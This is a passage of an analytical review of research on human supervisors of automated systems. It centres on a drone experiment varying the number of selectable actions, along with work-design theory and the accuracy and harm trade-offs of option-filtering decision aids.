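| Autonomy, two actions | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
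| Autonomy, four actions | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Autonomy, six actions | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Meaningfulness, two actions | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Meaningfulness, four actions | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Meaningfulness, six actions | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

"Growing over time" only partly describes the differences in perceived autonomy. After the first flight, the advantages of two, four and six actions over one were small and could have been due to chance. By the fifth, all three had roughly doubled or more. They then followed no common trend. The advantage of six actions stayed about the same, that of four rose after the last flight, and that of two shrank by almost half. The researchers compared each later rating only with the first, so their tests show that the differences were larger later than at the start, but not that they kept growing.

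The drop from 0.99 to 0.51 for two actions may be real. It is about 2.3 times its likely standard error, enough to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it is one of several comparisons a reader could pick out after seeing the table.

More than half of the early widening came from rising ratings among people with a choice. Between the first and fifth flights, perceived autonomy fell from 4.31 to 4.10 among people with one action but rose from 4.62 to 5.09 among people with two. One of the two autonomy questions asked whether participants could make decisions about preventing crashes independently, and people may agree with that more once they have learned how to do it. People with only one button to press have less chance to learn. If so, having a single action mainly kept people from gaining the sense of autonomy that others gained with practice, and only slightly reduced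 what they had at the start.

The pattern for meaningfulness is clearer. Among people with one action, it fell at every rating, from 4.96 to 4.86, 4.72 and 4.53. In the other groups it ended slightly higher than it began. The last rating is hard to interpret because it followed the first crash that most people with one action had seen, whereas the other groups had been crashing drones throughout. But the advantage of the other groups over the one-action group had already grown by the ninth flight. This growth was statistically reliable for four and six actions and just short of reliable for two.

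Among people with one action, meaningfulness fell by about 0.03 points per flight between the first and ninth flights. At that rate, it would reach the bottom of the scale after roughly 120 more flights, which a busy supervisor might handle in a few shifts. The decline presumably levels off well before then, but the session was too short to show where.

### Decision times and Hick's law

People with one action decided faster than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ reliably from one another. The model's estimates of average decision time at the four rating points are below.

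| Selectable actions | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.0 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| Two | 4.5 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 3.6 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| Four | 3.9 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
| Six | 4.1 seconds | 3.3 seconds | 3.6 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

On average, responses took 0.49 seconds longer with two actions than with one, but 0.11 seconds less with six than with two. Hick's law predicts that response times grow with the logarithm of the number of options. In *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?*, Liu, Gori and colleagues (2020) put the slope in Hick's own experiments with lamps and keys at about 200 milliseconds per bit. At that rate, going from one option to two should add 0.12 seconds, about a quarter of the observed increase, and going from two to six should add another 0.24 seconds rather than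 reduce the time.

The experiment is a poor test of the law, though. The margin of error on the difference between two and six actions is nearly 0.3 seconds either way, so an effect as small as the predicted one could easily go undetected. All six labels were on the screen in every group, so people with two selectable actions had nearly as much to look at as people with six. Participants also had ten seconds to think about the emergency before timing began, and many may have known what they wanted to do by the time the buttons appeared.

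The drone task also differs in a more basic way from the tasks Hick studied. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that the learned reactions in his tasks seldom take more than a second, whatever the number of signals, while the drone decisions took three or four. Most of that time must have been spent reading, thinking and moving the mouse, and Liu and colleagues advise designers to study visual search and decision-making directly instead of relying on Hick's law.

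The half-second difference most likely arose because people with one action had nothing to decide. They could press the button without working out whether the action was right, and after a few flights they had good reason to trust it. Practice saved more time than offering fewer actions did. Participants with six actions became 0.8 seconds faster between the first and second rating points, twice the average difference between having six actions and having one.

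### Accuracy and the tempting wrong answers

Participants with one action saved the drone almost every time in the first nine flights because the researchers had built the system so that the one remaining action was always correct. A drone that carried out the action automatically would have done at least as well. The result therefore doesn't show that supervisors decide better with a short list, since these participants had no real decision to make.

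The comparison between two, four and six actions is more informative. Faas and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy when they averaged over the nine flights. Their model of accuracy over time gives a different result, shown here with the score expected from picking at random.

| Selectable actions | Random picking | First rating point | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 48% | 70% | 62% |
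| Four | 25% | 46% | 57% | 60% |
| Six | 17% | 33% | 50% | 61% |

At the start, people with six actions were about 15 percentage points less accurate than people with two, a significant difference. The gap was about 20 points at the second rating point and was gone by the third. The shorter list seems to have helped beginners until the others caught up. On average, only extreme restriction improved performance, but this early advantage could matter to a company that trains new supervisors on live vehicles.

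With two actions, accuracy was only 48%, slightly worse than guessing, at least partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. Accuracy was probably so low because the researchers chose the most common wrong answer from the earlier study as the second action, so the system had removed only the four mistakes that people were least likely to make.

This makes the experiment a harsh test of the view that fewer options are better, because removing actions that hardly anyone would select prevents few errors. The system in Straitouri and colleagues' wildfire game, which did improve results, removed bad choices whether or not people found them tempting. A drone system that removed the tempting mistakes and kept the absurd ones might have produced a large gain in accuracy with two actions. It might also have made supervisors feel they had less of a choice, because someone choosing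 between flying away from a tree and flying into it has only one serious option.

The harsh test is useful for studying autonomy because participants with two actions faced a choice that was hard to get right. Their autonomy ratings therefore do not come from having a second button they could safely ignore. A designer who adds an obviously useless action beside the recommended one cannot assume the same effect.

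### What the sample could have missed

Faas and colleagues say cautiously that extra options "may not" bring further benefits once people have some choice. The caution is justified, because failing to find a difference in sense of autonomy between supervisors with two actions and those with six doesn't show that two are as good as six.

Before the experiment, the researchers calculated that 271 people would give them a 95% chance of detecting whether the four groups differed at all, assuming a medium-sized effect. A true difference between any two groups, with about 68 people in each, would have to be roughly 0.48 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being significant. Correcting for all six possible pairs, as the researchers did, raises this to about 0.6.

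The standard errors in the model imply that people's average ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.24 points on the autonomy scale. The smallest difference that the experiment could reliably detect was therefore about 0.6 points without the correction and 0.7 with it. The second action raised autonomy by 0.61 points, and the experiment could well have missed an equally large rise from the next four actions combined.

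The best estimate of the difference between two actions and six is 0.19 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.6, so the extra actions could slightly reduce autonomy or double the benefit of having a choice. Detecting a true difference of 0.19 points with 80% power would take about 650 people per group, nearly ten times as many as took part. It still seems more likely than not that the benefits level off after two actions, partly because Dietvorst and colleagues found a similar pattern in much larger groups, where people wanted to be able to adjust a forecast but cared little about how far they could adjust it.

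Another statistical problem affects the comparisons with one action. Faas and colleagues used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the scores and checks whether some groups tend to rank higher. With four groups, its statistic, *H*, has to exceed 7.8 to be significant. They say they ran the test on averages over the repeated questionnaires, and the middle column below shows the values of *H* they reported. The right-hand column gives rough estimates of the *H* that one average per person should produce, based on the group differences and standard errors in their model.

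| Rating | Reported *H* | Expected from one average per person |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived autonomy | 38.4 | About 16 |
| Meaningfulness | 15.5 | About 5 |
| Workload | 30.7 | About 5 |

One possible explanation is that the test counted several ratings from the same person as if they came from different people. This would exaggerate the evidence, because someone who finds the work meaningful after the fifth flight will probably still find it meaningful after the ninth. The estimates assume that the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, so they could be somewhat off, but hardly by enough to explain such large gaps. The researchers published their data, so anyone can rerun the test to check this explanation.

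If the estimates are right, the effect on autonomy is still solid, but the average differences in meaningfulness and workload would no longer be significant. The changes between ratings give better support for the effect on meaningfulness, because the model used to analyze them does allow for repeated answers from the same person. They don't support the effect on workload, because in that model no group differed reliably from the one-action group after the first flight, and the differences barely changed after that. The claim that a single action lightens the workload is therefore the weakest of the main findings.

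### What the autonomy ratings measured

The autonomy question about feeling restricted comes close to describing the greyed-out buttons. The researchers averaged it with the question about preventing crashes independently. If only the answers about feeling restricted changed with the number of actions, they would have to differ by about 1.2 points between one action and two to produce the 0.61-point difference in the average. A difference that large is quite possible on a seven-point scale.

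Two details suggest that participants' ratings reflected more than the restriction visible on the screen. Participants with two active buttons and four greyed-out ones could also see that they were restricted, yet after the first flight they rated their autonomy only 0.14 points lower than those who could select all six. The screen was also equally restrictive in the first and fifth flights, but the difference in ratings between one action and two more than tripled over that period. Participants may have needed a few flights to realise that the restriction was permanent, but in that case they were responding to their situation over time and not just to the screen.

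The design cannot separate the effect of having fewer options from the effect of seeing options that are unavailable. Unavailable actions stayed on the screen as greyed-out buttons, so people with only one action also saw the most greyed-out buttons. If reactance theory is right, showing only the permitted action might have produced a smaller drop in perceived autonomy.

The open questions may have added to the reminders. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same participants, lists all three. The second asked why the other options were less suitable, and the third asked whether the participant would select any of them. People with one action therefore had to consider five actions they could not take, and they had to do so ten times. Real supervisors rarely fill in a form like this after each click. But the questions also gave people with a single button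 something to think about, and the job might have felt even emptier without them.

In *Don't blame me*, participants could also reject every action, although this always meant a crash. People with one action did so in 22 of 700 decisions (about 3%), compared with 11, 6 and 11 in the groups with two, four and six. Some of them may have been rebelling against the restriction, or may have distrusted a single option because they had nothing to compare it with. With numbers this small, a few people who rejected the action repeatedly could account for the difference.

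Motivation was measured even less thoroughly, with a single question about fun. Saving simulated drones from crashing may be fun however many actions are available, particularly if the drone survives every time. An optional eleventh flight could have shown whether people with one action were quicker to leave. Many of the experiments that Patall and colleagues pooled included a similar period of free time.

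The groups' different success rates make all the ratings harder to interpret. People with one action saw the drone survive nearly all of the first nine flights, while the others crashed it in a large share of theirs. If success makes people feel competent and enjoy a task more, it would have raised the one-action group's ratings and hidden part of the harm done by the restriction. This might explain why motivation hardly differed between the groups. Researchers could test this by giving some people one action that is right only about 60% of the time and comparing them with people who have two actions and succeed equally often.

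### Ten emergencies and a longer job

Few supervisors work under conditions like these. Every flight ended in an emergency, so participants never had the long uneventful stretches that make up much of supervision. They had seven seconds to decide, whereas someone supervising a driverless car that has stopped safely can take longer. Their decisions had no real consequences. Faas and colleagues estimate that the ten rounds involved only about ten minutes of interaction with the system.

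The participants were also novices. The researchers suggest that a restriction could affect expert drone pilots more than expert supervisors, because pilots are used to flying the drone themselves, while supervisors are used to stepping in only at certain points. A pilot would also be better at telling when the system had greyed out a sensible action. Novices may have accepted the restriction partly because they had no better action in mind, and the effect of being offered only one action could be much larger than 0.6 points for an experienced pilot.

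Supervision can look different in a longer job. The later field study *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors read anonymised conversations between students and an AI learning assistant, judged the assistant's behaviour and wrote feedback on at least five conversations a week. They consistently rated their autonomy highly and said little about it in discussions. They complained mainly that the task was repetitive, that they could not see whether their feedback changed anything, and that it gave them little contact with students.

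The study has no comparison group and did not vary the number of options, so it cannot confirm or refute the drone experiment. The tutors could also develop their own guidelines, which gave them much more freedom than any drone participant had. But their complaints suggest that a supervisor with enough autonomy may still find the work tedious or pointless. Drone participants learned within moments whether they had prevented a crash, while the tutors waited until the ninth week for a single change to the assistant based on their feedback and remained unsure afterwards whether their work mattered.

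The number of options came up once, when a tutor found the yes-or-no judgements too restrictive and wanted finer distinctions. Another tutor worked around the problem by passing some decisions to the teaching assistants. Two options were apparently too few for them, although two were enough to raise autonomy in the drone experiment. The difference may lie in the task, since a drone either crashes or doesn't, while a tutor may think an answer was mostly helpful but gave away slightly too much, which a yes-or-no judgement can't express.

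When the researchers later added a filter that let the tutors choose which conversations to review, most of them valued the control it gave them. They could pick the conversations they found most stimulating, but had no more options within each judgement than before. They still described the work as repetitive.

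## Whether lost autonomy becomes lost motivation, satisfaction and performance

The statistics tutors had plenty of autonomy but still found their work repetitive. Theories of work design, which explain how the content of a job affects the people who do it, would predict a better outcome. According to these theories, people with more control over their decisions feel more autonomous and find their work more meaningful, and over time they become more motivated, more satisfied and better at the job. If these theories are right, giving a supervisor few options could speed up their first few decisions but harm their performance months later.

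Effects usually shrink at each step of a causal chain. Suppose that a second option raises perceived autonomy by half a standard deviation, about what Faas and colleagues found for drone supervisors. Suppose also that each standard deviation of autonomy adds half a standard deviation of meaningfulness, and each standard deviation of meaningfulness adds half a standard deviation of satisfaction. Satisfaction would then rise by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125 standard deviations, which is too little for most experiments to detect. The theory could therefore be correct even though the drone experiment found no difference in motivation. But an effect that small would also matter less to an employer.

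### What work-design theory predicts

The classic theory is the job characteristics model, which Hackman and Oldham developed in the 1970s. It rates a job on the variety of skills it needs, whether the worker completes a whole piece of work (identity), how much the work matters to other people (significance), autonomy, and feedback. The ratings combine into a single score for how motivating the job should be:

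Score = (variety + identity + significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

Because the formula multiplies by autonomy, halving autonomy halves the score, however varied or important the job is. Later researchers have questioned whether multiplying predicts motivation better than adding. If adding is right, a supervisor offered only one manoeuvre could still find the job motivating because of its other features.

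In Hackman and Oldham's model, autonomy makes people feel responsible for their results, while meaningfulness comes from variety, identity and significance. A supervisor with one option may therefore stop feeling responsible for what the vehicle does, even if rescuing stranded passengers still seems worthwhile. Parker and Knight's newer SMART model (stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable work), which Faas and colleagues used in planning the drone experiment, links autonomy directly to meaningfulness. In this model, choice and control over decisions make work feel more autonomous and therefore more meaningful, which should support long-term motivation and satisfaction. A supervisor with one option may then come to see the rescue itself as pointless.

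The largest body of evidence comes from ordinary jobs. Humphrey, Nahrgang and Morgeson, in *Integrating motivational, social, and contextual work design features*, combined 259 studies with 219,625 participants. The table shows how much of the variation between workers they could explain with a job's motivational characteristics, including autonomy, variety and significance, and how much more they could explain by adding its social characteristics, such as support from colleagues.

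| Outcome | Motivational characteristics | Added by social characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 34% | 17% |
| Rated performance | 25% | 9% |
| Commitment to the organisation | 24% | 40% |
| Intention to leave | 2% | 24% |

The square root of each share of variance explained gives a multiple correlation, which is 0.58 for satisfaction and 0.50 for rated performance. These are upper limits for autonomy, because no single characteristic can correlate more strongly with an outcome than the whole group does. PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication, quotes the researchers as saying that autonomy and social support were the two best predictors of satisfaction. They added that giving workers more autonomy can raise pay and training costs, while more social support does not.

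Despite the number of participants, these associations are limited evidence about option sets. Employers may give more autonomy to people who already perform well, and contented people may describe every aspect of their job more favourably. Autonomy in a job also includes deciding when to work, which methods to use and what to do first, and a supervisor who is offered six manoeuvres instead of one gains very little of that.

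Motivational characteristics of the job explained almost none of the variation in intention to leave, while social ones explained about a quarter, which is another reason not to concentrate on the list of options. *Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026) cites earlier research in which autonomy, competence and relatedness together explained 60% of the variation in how meaningful people found their work, with relatedness the most important of the three. For someone who supervises vehicles alone in a control room, regular contact with colleagues could help more than extra options.

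Grant, Fried and Juillerat (2012) describe experimental evidence that more meaningful work can improve performance. The experiments connected fundraising callers with the people who benefited from their work. In one, new callers raised twice as many pledges in their first week as a control group, and they did not need more choice to do so. An employer could similarly pass on messages to supervisors from passengers they had helped, however many options the supervisors are offered.

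### Making a decision or carrying one out

There is much less evidence about supervisors of automation. Szalma (2014) argues that researchers who study how people work with machines have neglected motivation, either assuming that operators are already motivated or leaving it to employers to motivate them. Szalma also warns that automation can cause boredom, which is stressful and makes performance failures more likely.

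In *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect*, Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues (2024) tested several parts of the chain at a training factory in Aix-en-Provence. They had 102 students play the last worker on a snowshoe assembly line. Each student checked 30 nearly finished snowshoes, six of which had an assembly error, and completed the ones without errors. One group worked without help. In the second, an AI system decided whether each snowshoe had an error, and the students only carried out its decision. In the third, the system suggested an answer and the student decided.

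Students who made the final decision felt more autonomous than those who carried out the system's decisions. They also reported more identified motivation, which means doing a task because it seems worthwhile. Both differences were roughly 0.65 standard deviations, estimated from the test statistics. Intrinsic motivation, absorption and self-reported energy did not differ reliably. In the drone experiment, meaningfulness also differed but fun did not. Both experiments therefore support a link from lost autonomy to lost meaningfulness, but not to lower intrinsic motivation, satisfaction or performance.

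Passalacqua and colleagues varied who made the decision rather than the number of options. Their comparison still resembles the one between one and two drone actions, because students could give only one answer when the system decided and either of two when it advised. But the systems also differed in accuracy. The one that decided was always right, while the one that advised missed one of the six errors. The students knew how reliable the advice was, so checking it was useful. If the advice had been perfect, having the final say might have felt less meaningful.

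Students without AI help made every decision themselves, yet their average autonomy rating fell between those of the other two groups and did not differ reliably from either. The researchers suggest that inspecting without help was so repetitive that it felt less autonomous.

Everyone then inspected another 30 snowshoes. Among those who now had no AI help, students who had trained with the system that made the decisions did worse than those who had trained with advice. Taking decisions away therefore harmed later performance, but lost motivation need not be the cause, since people who have not practised making a decision will probably be worse at it. The result is also less secure than the number of participants suggests. Judging from the reported statistics, it rests on only about 30 people, presumably because the larger experiment had nine conditions after the training.

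In a related experiment in Passalacqua's doctoral thesis, *Exploring Psychosocial, Cognitive, and Behavioural Factors in Supply Chain Operations* (2024), partial automation of decisions led to more autonomy, meaningfulness, motivation and engagement than full automation did. The team published the experiment as *Safeguarding Worker Psychosocial Well-being in the Age of AI* (2025). The same seven researchers wrote both papers, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

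### An attempt to test the whole chain

Uszak's (2026) University of Central Florida dissertation, *A Eudaimonic (Self-Determined) Approach to Automated Driving Engagement for Increased Situational Awareness*, tested a longer version of the chain. Uszak expected an interface that supported drivers' autonomy and competence to satisfy those needs, make drivers more engaged and so improve their oversight of an automated car. In the experiment, 279 licensed drivers watched six road clips online and looked for hazards. Uszak measured their need satisfaction and engagement after each clip, along with their hazard detection, reaction times and situational awareness.

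The interface features did not reliably change need satisfaction or engagement, and the results did not support the proposed chain. This is discouraging for designers who hope to motivate supervisors through the interface, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when people lose autonomy. If the drivers felt about equally autonomous with every interface, the experiment could not show how a difference in autonomy would affect their engagement or performance. Uszak suggests that such effects may appear only with longer or more consequential exposure.

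The level of automation had clearer effects. Drivers reacted faster with fixed support but were more aware of the situation with adaptable or adaptive support. As these terms are usually used, a person adjusts adaptable automation, while adaptive automation adjusts itself. Since both improved awareness, the benefit probably did not depend on the driver controlling the adjustments. Engagement was more clearly associated with competence than with autonomy. The dissertation varied interface support and levels of automation, but not the number of actions a driver could select.

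### Loan consultants who lost the decision

Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, studied what happens when a machine takes over the central decision in someone's profession, which a study using a few minutes of road clips cannot show. They interviewed 53 employees and managers at a large banking group, and 11 people at the company that supplied the bank's AI system.

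The bank's loan consultants at first decided on loans themselves, and later a system gave them recommendations that they could change or ignore. From 2017, a new version decided on small loans of up to $100,000 and set their terms. Consultants still entered the customer's data and passed on the decision, but they could not overrule it or see how the system had reached it. A former chief executive of the system's supplier imagined a consultant asking, "What is actually the sense of my being here?" The question fits the loss of meaning that work-design theory predicts, although it came from an executive rather than a consultant.

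According to the summary by Faas and colleagues, some consultants began to alter the data they entered to influence the system's decisions. They seem to have been trying to regain influence rather than losing motivation, since someone who had stopped caring about the job would more likely enter the correct figures. This effort could harm performance in a way that a motivation questionnaire would miss.

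The bank had introduced the system partly because it blamed high default rates on consultants' inconsistent judgements. Altering the data would let those judgements influence decisions again, while the records would show that the system had made them. A vehicle supervisor with a short list of options might do something similar, such as misreporting an obstacle to make the system propose a different manoeuvre.

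Strich and colleagues' case study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the consultants' reaction came from losing control. The bank also took the decision away from them entirely instead of shortening a list of options. But the case covers far more time than the experiments. The researchers conducted the interviews in 2019, according to the University of Passau, about two years after the fully automated version became available.

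Evidence from other jobs changed by automation is mixed. Nikolova cites research in which industrial robots reduced the autonomy and meaningfulness of European workers' jobs. But in a survey of nearly 5,000 UK employees, those with more exposure to AI software reported more autonomy and more meaningful work, along with greater job insecurity. Both findings can be right, because AI software does not always take decisions away from people.

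### Does feeling autonomous make people more accurate?

The drone experiment seems to offer direct evidence that autonomy improves performance. Among participants with two, four or six actions, accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher for each extra point of perceived autonomy. Faas and colleagues adjusted for the number of actions and the stage of the experiment, so neither explains the association. They tested the other ratings in the same way, and the table shows how accuracy and decision time differed for each extra point on the seven-point scales.

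| Rating | Accuracy | Decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived autonomy | 5 points higher | No reliable difference |
| Meaningfulness | No reliable difference | 72 milliseconds longer |
| Task motivation | No reliable difference | 103 milliseconds longer |
| Workload | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

People who found the work more meaningful and motivating took longer over their decisions but were no more accurate. The link between autonomy and accuracy here therefore does not seem to involve meaningfulness or motivation.

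A simpler explanation is that success made people feel autonomous. Participants rated their autonomy only after learning whether the drone had survived, and those who had just crashed one had good reason to doubt that they could prevent crashes independently. Skill alone could also produce the association, since people who understood the instruments would have saved more drones and felt more capable of deciding on their own. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that motivation and decision-making probably affect each other.

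Even if the whole association arose because autonomy improves accuracy, it would only weakly support offering a longer list. The extra autonomy from a second action would raise accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while participants lost roughly 40 points when they could also choose a wrong action.

The experiment's published data would allow a better test. Researchers could check whether, among people with the same record so far, those who feel more autonomous after one flight do better in later flights. In a new experiment, they could ask participants about autonomy before revealing the result.

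Another experiment found an association in the opposite direction. De Vreede, Raghavan and de Vreede (2021), in *Design Foundations for AI Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 423 students a logic puzzle in which they assigned roles and working hours to four employees. A chatbot provided all the information they needed, either automatically or when they asked for it. Students who could ask felt more autonomous, by between 0.3 and 0.9 points on a seven-point scale.

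De Vreede and colleagues report that people with constant AI support felt less autonomous, but they do not compare accuracy between the two groups. In their statistical model of the ratings and results, higher perceived autonomy was associated with lower accuracy (path coefficient −0.159). Faas and colleagues describe the study as showing that people with constant support performed better.

The simple correlation between autonomy and accuracy was close to zero, at 0.03. Adjusting for perceived competence alone, the other need the researchers expected to affect accuracy, gives a figure of about 0.02, based on the correlations they report. The negative path must therefore depend on other features of the model, and it is poor evidence that autonomy makes people less accurate.

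The same study better supports a link between perceived autonomy and satisfaction. Perceived autonomy correlated with satisfaction at 0.40 and with engagement at 0.36, and the association with satisfaction remained in the model. But students rated all of these in the same session, and the satisfaction questions were about the chatbot and the puzzle, not a job. The experiment also varied how people received information, while everyone faced the same decisions.

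Varying people's sense of choice at random avoids the problem that success can itself create that sense. Ziv and colleagues (2022) did this in *Providing choice of feedback affects perceived choice but does not affect performance*, using a computer task in which participants classified shapes by rules that kept switching. One group chose whether to receive feedback after every response or after each block of 24, while a comparison group had no choice. The group with a choice rated their perceived choice at 8.41 out of 10, compared with 5.47 for the other group. The difference was one standard deviation, about twice the effect of offering a second drone action on perceived autonomy.

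The two groups did not differ reliably in speed, accuracy or mood, so feeling that one has a choice does not guarantee better performance. But participants averaged more than 22 correct responses out of 24 in every practice block, which left little room for accuracy to improve. A simple comparison of two groups of 49 would also have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the average effect on performance in the meta-analysis by Patall and colleagues (*d* = 0.32). The choice was also about feedback, whereas a choice about how to respond to the shapes would have been closer to a supervisor's decision.

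### When more autonomy does harm

Work-design researchers do not all expect more autonomy to be better. Warr's vitamin model compares it to a vitamin that people need but that becomes harmful in large doses. The simplest way to write such a curve is:

*W* = *a* + *bA* − *cA*²

Here *W* is well-being, *A* is autonomy, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants, with *b* and *c* positive. Well-being rises until autonomy reaches *b* / (2*c*) and then falls. If *b* is 6 and *c* is 0.5, for example, well-being peaks at an autonomy level of 6, and a job with a level of 8 gives the same well-being as one with a level of 4.

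Theories of person–job fit hold that the best level of autonomy is the amount a person wants, and that people suffer when they have more or less. A list of options that is too short for an experienced pilot could therefore be too long for a trainee. The average across a mixed group might show no effect of the number of options, even if many people in it had too much or too little autonomy.

Faas and colleagues cite research linking both too little and too much autonomy to lower motivation and well-being at work. They suggest that a very long list of options could make people feel less autonomous, because they would no longer feel able to make an informed decision. Their own participants showed no sign of this, since those with six actions gave the highest autonomy ratings. Supervisors seem more likely to be harmed by having full responsibility for a decision without enough information or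 training to make it, which could happen even with only two options.

An experiment with online workers suggests that the benefits of autonomy also depend on the task. In *The Effects of Autonomy and Task meaning in Algorithmic Management of Crowdwork*, Toyoda, Lucas and Gratch (2020) asked 560 people to count cells in microscope images. Some learned that the work would help diagnose malaria, while others counted "target objects" for no stated reason. The researchers also described the algorithm that gave feedback as either a supportive assistant or a supervisor. Everyone had to complete 25 images and could then stop or continue up to 100.

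Toyoda and colleagues varied how an algorithm presented itself to workers, not how many options they had. Workers who knew the purpose of their work responded well when the algorithm seemed to support their autonomy, but when the work had no stated purpose, people were more productive if the algorithm appeared as a supervisor. One explanation is that people who see no reason to do a task use their freedom to do less of it. If the result carries over to control rooms, a longer list of options would do little for supervisors who already think their job is pointless.

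### What a longer study would have to measure

To find out whether a short list of options harms motivation and performance at work, researchers would need to follow professional supervisors for weeks and randomly assign them short or long lists. Both groups should also have similar success rates, so that the length of the list is the only difference between them. This would be possible in routine cases where several manoeuvres are safe.

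Supervisors should rate their autonomy before they learn how a decision turned out. If restricting options affects autonomy first, meaningfulness next and motivation last, weekly ratings should change in that order. Researchers would also need to ask separately whether supervisors enjoy the work, find it worthwhile and feel responsible for it, because the two work-design models make different predictions about the last two.

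Measuring behaviour would be more informative than asking another question about fun. The researchers could record missed alerts, absences, resignations and whether people volunteer for extra shifts. They should also look for workarounds like those of the loan consultants by comparing what supervisors report to the system with what the cameras show. Occasional simulated sessions without the system's help would test whether supervisors with short lists were losing the skill to decide for themselves.

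Finding enough professionals would be difficult. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in satisfaction of 0.2 standard deviations, a study with two separate groups would need about 390 supervisors in each. If each supervisor instead worked with both a short and a long list, about 120 in total would be enough, assuming a correlation of 0.7 between a person's ratings with the two lists.

If supervisors switch between lists, the short list could feel worse to those who had the long one first, because of reactance, so half of them should start with each. It would also help to ask them beforehand how much autonomy they want at work, because a trainee and a former pilot may react to the same six options in opposite ways.

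## What changes when the system that removes options is wrong

In the first nine flights of the drone experiment, the simulated AI system never greyed out the action that would save the drone. A real system would sometimes grey it out, and the benefit of a shorter list depends on the right action staying on it. If the system removes that action, the supervisor has to choose a wrong one, even if they would have found the right one without help.

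Suppose a supervisor with a full list picks the right action 60% of the time. A filter then cuts the list to two options and keeps the right one with probability *r*. When the right action is still on the list, the supervisor picks it 75% of the time, so accuracy with the filter is 0.75 × *r*. The filter improves accuracy only if *r* exceeds 0.60 / 0.75, or 80%. A filter that keeps the right action three times out of four would lower accuracy to 56%.

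If the filter leaves one option and the supervisor has to take it, accuracy is simply *r*.

| Chance that the right action stays | Accuracy with two options left | Accuracy with one option left |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 90% | 68% | 90% |
| 80% | 60% | 80% |
| 70% | 53% | 70% |
| 60% | 45% | 60% |

A system that keeps the right action among its top two 90% of the time will rank it first less often, so leaving one option is not always the most accurate choice, although it appears to be in every row. If the system ranks the right action first only 65% of the time, leaving two options gives 68% accuracy and leaving one gives 65%. A second option is worth its risks when the system often ranks the right action second and the supervisor is good at spotting it there.

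The 80% threshold is the supervisor's accuracy with the full list divided by their accuracy when the short list contains the right action. It rises as supervisors learn to manage without help. At the first rating point in the drone experiment, people with six actions were right 33% of the time and people with two were right 48% of the time, so a fallible filter would have needed to keep the right action in about 69% of cases. By the third rating point the scores were 61% and 62%, so the threshold was about 98%. These estimates are noisy, and the system was less helpful than it could have been because it kept the most tempting mistakes on the list. Still, a filter that helps trainees could easily hinder them once they know the job.

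Designers would also have to measure *r* on actual requests for help, rather than use the vehicle's general reliability. A vehicle may choose the right manoeuvre 99% of the time in ordinary traffic, but a remote supervisor sees only the cases in which it got stuck, and its proposals are probably worse in those cases.

### Mistakes that the filter causes

Higher average accuracy can hide new mistakes. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, studied systems that make people choose from a shortened list, as the drone experiment did by greying out buttons. They count a decision as harmed if the person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system.

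With a filter that keeps the right action 90% of the time, the same supervisor's average accuracy rises from 60% to 67.5%. If the filter's errors are unrelated to the supervisor's, it removes the right action in 10% of the cases the supervisor would have got right, which is 6% of all decisions. It also turns 13.5% of decisions from wrong to right, for a net gain of 7.5 points. An employer might accept this, but people harmed in the 6% could fairly complain that the supervisor would have chosen correctly without the filter.

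The 6% could be much higher or lower. The filter harms no decisions if the machine fails only in situations where the supervisor would also have chosen wrongly, and 10% of them if it fails only where the supervisor would have chosen correctly. Testing the machine and the supervisor separately would not show how often their mistakes overlap.

This calculation also assumes that shortening a list never causes someone to miss a right answer that is still on it. That seems reasonable, but Straitouri and colleagues point out that it can't be verified, because nobody can observe the same person making the same decision both with and without the filter. Experiments can test the weaker assumption that, when the shorter list contains the right answer, people do at least as well with it on average. Under that assumption, the harm in the example could be anywhere from 6% to 42% of decisions. The upper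 limit is cautious because it also includes every case in which the supervisor alone would have been wrong and the filter keeps the right action. Even so, the range is too wide to reassure anyone running a control room.

Designers can choose how much of this risk to take. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) explains that conformal prediction lets them trade the chance that the right answer is missing against the length of the list. A 95% guarantee still leaves the right answer off one list in 20, or about two lists in a shift of 40 requests. Straitouri and colleagues developed a method that instead lets the designer cap the average rate of harm. When they applied it to human predictions from two earlier studies, they found a trade-off between harm and accuracy, so the list that produces the most right answers may not do the least harm.

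Their guarantee holds on average and assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. A company that tuned its filter in a dry city in summer could not rely on the guarantee in the first week of snow.

### Advice that people can ignore

Wrong advice does damage only if the supervisor follows it. Time, training and independent information can make that less likely, but they cannot restore an option that the system has removed.

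*Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which 100 young adults did a simulated military task. They had ten seconds to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly artillery unit to engage it. An automated aid recommended a pairing, which participants could accept or replace with their own choice. They could also click a button to see the distances behind the recommendation. The last column below shows what would have happened if participants had been able to select only the recommended pairing and had always done so in time.

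| Aid | Accuracy when people could ignore it | Accuracy if they had to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | Not applicable |
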